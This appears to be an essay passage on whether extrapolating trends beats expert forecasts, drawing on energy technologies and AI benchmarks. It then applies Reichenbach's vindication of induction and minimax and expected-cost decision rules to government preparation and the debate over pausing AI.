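The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* wrongly forecast, year after year, that solar power would level off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters would see a record year and expect the next one to be flat or slightly lower. United Nations forecasters also kept wrongly expecting falling birth rates to flatten. Both groups were right that the trend had to end at some point, but they could not infer from this when it would end.

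The problem extended beyond one agency. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of energy and the economy had underestimated the spread of renewables and overestimated their costs. Many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. Wagenvoort (2026) found in a doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, that the standard ways of fitting S-curves are themselves biased.

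Solar power also had a false trend break. Its cost rose for several years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive. A forecaster who used only data from after the rise began would have predicted still higher costs. Nagy and colleagues extended the long-run decline instead, and prices soon fell again.

Extrapolating the official speed record for jet aircraft would have led to the opposite mistake. The record rose from 976 kilometres per hour in 1945 to 3,332 in 1965. Another 20 years of growth at the same percentage rate would have taken it to about 11,400 by 1985. Instead, it reached 3,530 in 1976 and has stayed there. A forecaster in 1965 who knew about engines and military budgets could easily have made a more accurate forecast than the trend line, though she would have had to trust that knowledge over 20 years of evidence.

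These examples show that continuing a trend can be much better or much worse than expert judgement. They don't show which kind of mistake is more common, because people choose them to make a point.

### Trends against experts

The hindcasts mostly compare one formula with another. Far fewer studies have compared formulas with people.

The best direct comparison of expert and model-based forecasts is by Meng and colleagues (2021). They compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with what happened, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Some of the forecasts came from experts and others from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the models did better than the experts. But all the methods tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

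Experts may do better when they describe a technology instead of predicting its cost. The geothermal paper reports work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much builders had to customise them. The researchers then looked up how quickly technologies of that type had become cheaper. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

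This method is promising for a new technology with no data series of its own. The experts only decide which row of Reichenbach's grid the technology resembles, and the forecast comes from the other rows. But all three technologies used to test the method survived.

Trend forecasts are not always the most accurate. The 2024 review also describes a study in which a Lotka–Volterra model, a type biologists devised for interacting populations, predicted more accurately than Moore's law or S-curves did.

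A broader comparison comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

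The Institute compared the forecasters with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat either algorithm. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

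This supports the second claim, though less than it might seem to. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which the Institute says is partly why the algorithms did well. The result also covers nuclear weapons, carbon capture and AI together, so it is only indirect evidence about a technology that changes fast.

### What people expected of AI

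The same tournament's AI forecasts clearly support the first claim. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The largest surprise was that an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%.

The superforecasters had also expected spending on AI training to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, according to *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%.

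The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimists about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Using a formula might not have made their forecasts more accurate. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for the equipment that makes this hydrogen, several reasonable versions of Wright's law give very different costs even with the same learning rate.

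By late 2024 some forecasters had adjusted. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. They were mostly junior people with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
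| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the rest. Their stated uncertainty was roughly right for most of the tests. Between 70% and 87% of their 80% intervals contained the right answer, depending on the test, but only 58% did for revenue.

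Their reasons bear on the second claim, because some extended trends and some didn't. Epoch AI suspects that many people got Cybench wrong partly because they discussed how hard the test was instead of extending its past scores. Many did extend the revenue trend, assuming that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

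Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over a longer period and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took what these leaders expected in six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have forecast well.

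Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the earlier rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between. He did extend trends, but he gave too much weight to the slower one.

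The choice of starting date greatly affects forecasts for FrontierMath. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 wants to predict the score for September 2026. Because a score can't exceed 100%, she extends the trend in the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. If she starts from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score to 24%, she predicts about 55%. If she starts a month earlier, when the best score was 2%, she predicts about 89%. Both forecasts are too low, but the first misses by a wide margin while the second is fairly accurate.

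Sometimes forecasters have no trend to extend. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The median was off by about 28 years. Applying the straight rule to AI's record on these problems would have been even less accurate, since the record contained only failures and the rule would have predicted more of them.

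Some forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI research becoming automated within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated that the measures they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this estimate to about 75%. For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded their forecast.

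### Errors in common

The scored AI forecasts provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. The superforecasters' four misses in the 2022 tournament came largely from one mistake, misjudging how quickly language models would improve. FrontierMath scores, time horizons and revenue have all risen partly because developers found better ways to train the same models. If that progress had stalled in 2025, many of the same people would have forecast too high on nearly every question, and forecasters who expected a plateau would now have the best record.

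The 53 technologies in the hindcasts share fewer causes, so they are better evidence about trend forecasts in general, though AI is not among them. A meta-inductivist who scored methods on AI alone would have many questions but only a few separate episodes to learn from.

People also tend to follow a measure because it has been smooth. METR's graph of time horizons became famous after its points fell near a straight line, and few people would have extended it if the points had been scattered. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on many other tasks are harder to project. If we judge trend forecasting only by the series people choose to extend, it will look more reliable than it is.

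The AI Digest survey partly avoids this problem because its organisers chose the five tests before they knew the 2025 results. To test the second claim properly, they would also have needed to write down a trend forecast for each test at the start, including the date from which to extend the trend. Without that date, anyone looking back at FrontierMath can defend either 55% or 89% as the trend forecast.

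## When the best available forecast justifies action

Suppose a government accepts that extending the trend is the best way it has to forecast AI. It still has to decide how much to spend on the basis of that forecast. Reichenbach held that his vindication, though it gives no knowledge of the future, supplies "a sufficient reason for action", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Whether he was right depends on the action, especially on how much would be lost by taking it if the forecast were wrong.

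### The cost of casting the net

Reichenbach compared making predictions to casting a net in an unexplored sea. *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction* (Shaffer, 2019) quotes a 1936 version in which he recommended a finely meshed net because it improves the chance of a catch if there are any fish.

Marc Lange objected that the advice to cast the net "presumes that there is no cost to trying", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man who is already at sea with a net on board loses almost nothing by throwing it in. But if the trip would use up a month's fuel, he should first ask how likely he is to find fish. Schurz (2021), in *Reichenbach’s best alternative account to the problem of induction*, retells the story as a choice about whether to take a net on the voyage, in which the man can only gain.

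Lange's objection has little force against making a trend forecast, but it is a strong objection to acting on one. Anyone can extend a curve in an afternoon, but building a data centre because of the forecast costs billions. Reichenbach's proof concerns which estimate to adopt, and nearly all the spending comes after that choice.

Reichenbach acknowledged that "our stake is not low", because our lives depend on our inductions. But his examples were bets that nobody can avoid, such as betting that food will nourish us tomorrow, whereas building a data centre is optional.

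*Going For Broke* (2010) compares the vindication with desperate moves in games. An ice hockey team that is one goal down near the end may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This makes the team more likely to score, but it raises the opponents' chance of scoring even more, so it is a bad idea in the middle of the game. In the last minute it makes sense, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

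A bridge player may be able to make her contract only if the king of trumps is on her right, although the bidding suggests it is on her left. Playing for that chance may not be worthwhile, because failing could leave her two tricks short instead of one, which is much worse in some forms of the game.

According to *Going For Broke*, induction has no degrees of defeat and no deadline, since philosophers can go on discussing Hume for centuries. Technology forecasting usually involves both. A company that builds for a trend that doesn't continue is worse off than one that stayed out, and it has to choose by a certain date.

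### Declining to forecast

Making no forecast does better than induction if every method fails and errors are penalized, as Briesen pointed out. It can also do better when some methods work. Suppose a forecaster gains one point for a correct forecast, loses three for a wrong one, and scores zero if she makes none. She gains from forecasting only if she is right more than three quarters of the time, and Reichenbach's vindication doesn't establish whether she will be.

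Reichenbach replied that we need induction "for the purpose of action". This is a poor answer to a scientist, who can leave a question open for decades, but a better one to a government. A ministry that refuses to forecast AI will still have a budget for computer security next year. If the budget makes no allowance for AI, the results will be the same as if the ministry had predicted that AI would stop improving.

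The ministry can therefore suspend judgement, but it can't avoid having a policy. Doing nothing is one of its options, and it has to compare the drawbacks of that option with those of the others.

### Dominance and the worst case

Decision theorists have rules for choosing between options without using probabilities. Shaffer mentions that he has reconstructed Reichenbach's vindication formally using two of them, dominance and maximin. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the world is like, and better in at least one case. Someone who follows maximin (also called minimax when the outcomes are losses) picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

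A table of outcomes by Salmon, which Schurz reproduces, lets us try out both rules:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Success | Failure |
| Another method | Success or failure | Failure |

Induction is never worse than the other method here and may be better, so it dominates. (Schurz adds a question mark to the last cell, because a clairvoyant might succeed there.) Maximin only permits induction, because the worst outcome in both rows is failure. To prefer induction, we have to add that ties go to the option with the better best outcome.

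Neither argument works if acting has even a tiny cost and not acting is free. Suppose the fisherman's catch would be worth £1,000 and casting the net costs £1. If he casts, he either gains £999 or loses £1. If he doesn't, he gains and loses nothing. Casting no longer dominates, because it is worse than not casting if the sea is empty. Under maximin, he should now leave the net in the boat, since the worst result of casting is a loss of £1. Most people would find it absurd to give up a chance of gaining £999 just to avoid risking £1.

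Maximin can still favour trying when the alternative is bad enough. Reichenbach's patient will die without the operation, so he has nothing to lose by having it, unless a failed operation would make his death earlier or more painful.

### Whether to prepare

In many decisions about technology, acting and doing nothing can both be expensive. Suppose a ministry can protect its computers against attacks that AI will make possible if the present trend holds for two more years. Protection costs £c million and works completely. Without it, the ministry will lose £100 million to attacks if the trend holds and nothing if it breaks.

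The ministry follows the minimax loss rule if it picks the option with the smallest worst-case cost. Another rule, minimax regret, is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the extra amount the ministry pays for not having chosen the option that would have been best in the circumstances.

| Cost of preparing | Choice | Cost if trend holds | Cost if trend breaks | Largest loss | Largest regret |
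|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prepare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Don't prepare | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 | Prepare | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | Don't prepare | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

If preparing costs 10, both rules favour it. If it costs 60, minimax loss still favours it, because 60 is less than 100, but minimax regret doesn't. If a ministry prepares needlessly, its regret is the 60 it spent. If it is caught unprepared, it loses 100, but it would have had to spend 60 to prevent this, so its regret is only 40. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) calculates the regret of a missed warning the same way, as the loss minus the cost of protection.

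*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that the two rules are equivalent only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable result is the same whatever happens. The ministry's best result varies, since it must pay at least 60 if the trend holds but could pay nothing if the trend breaks.

Minimax loss favours preparing at any cost below 100, and minimax regret at any cost below 50. Neither rule depends on how likely the trend is to hold. A ministry that follows minimax loss would spend 99 to avoid a loss of 100, even with excellent evidence that the trend was about to break.

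Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often choose their scenarios in a similarly arbitrary way. Suppose preparing costs 60 and somebody adds a scenario in which AI progress speeds up and the attacks cost 200. The largest regret of not preparing rises from 40 to 140, so minimax regret now favours preparing, however unlikely the new scenario is.

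Anderson and Zachary also warn that people can game regret rules by adding options. Suppose the ministry could prepare and also buy shares in AI companies, which would gain 40 if the trend held and lose 90 if it broke. Its total cost would then be 20 or 150. Minimax regret ranks this option last of the three, but adding it lowers the best achievable cost from 60 to 20 if the trend holds. The largest regret of not preparing therefore rises to 80, while that of preparing alone stays at 60. So an official who wants the ministry to prepare can change the recommendation by proposing a reckless investment that nobody will make. *Econometrics For Decision Making* denies that this sensitivity is a sound reason to dismiss the rule, but it is awkward for a public body.

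With a probability, the choice is simpler. If p is the probability that the trend holds, not preparing costs 100p on average and preparing costs c. The ministry should therefore prepare if

p > c/100.

Suppose preparing for an event would prevent a loss of 100. Preparing is then justified at a probability above 10% if it costs 10, and above 60% if it costs 60. Weather forecasters have long used this rule, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with AI, notes that it is often worth preparing for an extreme event even when the probability is small.

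Even if a ministry declines to estimate p, the other two rules lead it to decide as if it had. The formula shows that, in this example, a ministry that follows minimax regret prepares in exactly the cases where it would if it thought the trend had an even chance of holding. One that follows minimax loss acts as if the trend were certain to hold.

### The missing probability

Reichenbach's vindication can't supply p, because a blind posit has no known probability.

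For AI's record since 2019, the straight rule gives an estimate of 1, Laplace's rule gives 0.89, and the rule that subtracts 5/n gives 0.29. If preparing costs 60, the first two estimates favour it and the third doesn't. Reichenbach's proof supports all three rules equally, so it permits the ministry either to spend the 60 or to keep it.

To get a usable probability, the ministry needs an appraised posit, based on a track record or on cross-induction from other technologies. If more than 60% of comparable trends held for another two years, the ministry should spend the 60. Comparable trends are hard to find, since AI has improved faster than any of the technologies in the hindcasts. Scott Alexander's estimate of a 22% chance of a break within two years would put p at 0.78, but only if trends last as long as his rule assumes.

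The probability should also come from a source that people have checked. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states the same rule for deciding when to protect a road, but for a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning that ice forms on 30% of the occasions when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other probability. A road authority can check this over hundreds of winter nights, but since 2019 there have been only three non-overlapping two-year periods in which to check a two-year forecast of AI.

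The economist Charles Manski thinks researchers should admit such ignorance instead of hiding it behind an exact figure. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists "wishful extrapolation" (extrapolating from untenable assumptions) among the practices that make predictions look more certain than they are. Manski prefers weaker assumptions that more people can accept, even though they usually give a range instead of a single number.

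A range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Suppose the evidence shows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.8. The ministry should prepare if preparing costs less than 30 and shouldn't if it costs more than 80. It needs better evidence or some further rule only if the cost falls between those figures.

It can also help to start from the costs. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) proposes working out how much a policy can cost, relative to the harm it is meant to prevent, before it stops being worthwhile. Two officials who put p at 0.65 and 0.95 disagree widely about AI, but both should vote to spend 60. They may still disagree about whether the cost is 60, because, as the paper points out, a policy can have political and social costs as well as financial ones, and these may differ between officials and the public.

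### Actions that need the probability least

Cheap precautions are the easiest to justify. If preparing costs 1, the ministry should do so unless it is at least 99% sure that the trend will break, and nobody has good enough evidence about AI to be that sure.

A less probable forecast can also justify an action if the action is reversible. Suppose preparing costs 60, but the ministry can recover 50 if the trend breaks, perhaps by renting equipment instead of buying it. Preparing then costs 60p + 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than the average cost of not preparing, 100p, whenever p is above 0.2. Being able to reverse the action lowers the required probability from 60% to 20%.

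Other measures are useful whether or not the trend holds. If the new protection also prevents 50 in losses from ordinary attacks in either case, its net cost is 10, so the ministry needs a probability of only 10%. If it prevents 60 or more, preparing dominates and the ministry doesn't need a probability. This is the only case in which the ministry can choose as safely as Schurz's fisherman, who loses nothing by bringing a net.

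These calculations assume that the precaution works. If it prevents only half the damage from the AI attacks, it saves 50 instead of 100, and the ministry should not pay 60 for it even if the trend is certain to hold. People who argue from a trend to a policy often focus mostly on the trend, although the policy can be useless even if the forecast is right.

### The campaign to slow AI down

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's graph of time horizons helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They presume the graph also convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off. The same trend can support both conclusions because campaigners and investors have different goals and fear different losses.

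A more recent argument for urgency started from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz wrote that by "a naive extrapolation" we may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thought that if it came this quickly, it would probably kill everyone, and he mentioned stopping the AI companies as one way to prevent it. He acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might hit bottlenecks.

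Mowshowitz doesn't need to show that the extrapolation is probably right. If stopping would prevent a loss 1,000 times as large as the one it causes, a probability above 0.1% is enough. This makes his argument much harder to dismiss than a prediction, but it also makes it risky, because if someone imagines a large enough loss, even a probability too small to estimate will seem to justify action.

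His opponents can point to enormous losses too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that he believes people can build it safely. If he is right about those states, a pause may do far too much harm for a 0.1% probability to justify. And if a pause is infeasible, as he says, trying for one may achieve nothing even if the trend holds.

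Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. His proposal is therefore partly reversible, although the United States couldn't recover any lead it had lost in the meantime. This reversibility lowers the probability needed to justify the proposal. He and Amodei mainly disagree about the harms and benefits of a pause, and nobody can settle that by extending METR's curve.

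### Using a trend to justify waiting

People can also use a trend as a reason to wait. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. He didn't argue for delay, but an official who read this might have concluded there was no need to hurry.

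This conclusion needs the same support as a case for acting. Manski gives the example of a doctor who can either observe a patient or aggressively treat a possible illness. Observation avoids side effects and treatment is better at preventing the illness, so neither is right by default, and the choice depends on how large each effect is.

Suppose the ministry can wait a year and suppose, generously, that it will then know whether the trend will hold. Preparing in a hurry will cost 70 instead of 60. The ministry will pay this only if the trend holds, so waiting costs 70p on average, which is less than 60 if p is below about 0.86. But if the trend holds, there may also be a one in five chance that the attacks come before the ministry is ready. Waiting then costs 76p on average and is better only if p is below about 0.79. So the ministry needs to know something about p to justify waiting, just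 as it does to justify acting.

Waiting also assumes that someone will notice when the trend changes. That assumption is becoming less reliable, since Kinniment and colleagues say AI's abilities are getting harder to measure.

Delaying action because of a forecast date requires an accurate starting level as well as an accurate growth rate. Suppose a company wants to be ready before AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. If the time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the company has a little over seven months. But ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. If that also applies to the newest models, the company has one to two months less. If it needs six months to prepare, it could wait another month under the first estimate but should already have started under the corrected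 one.
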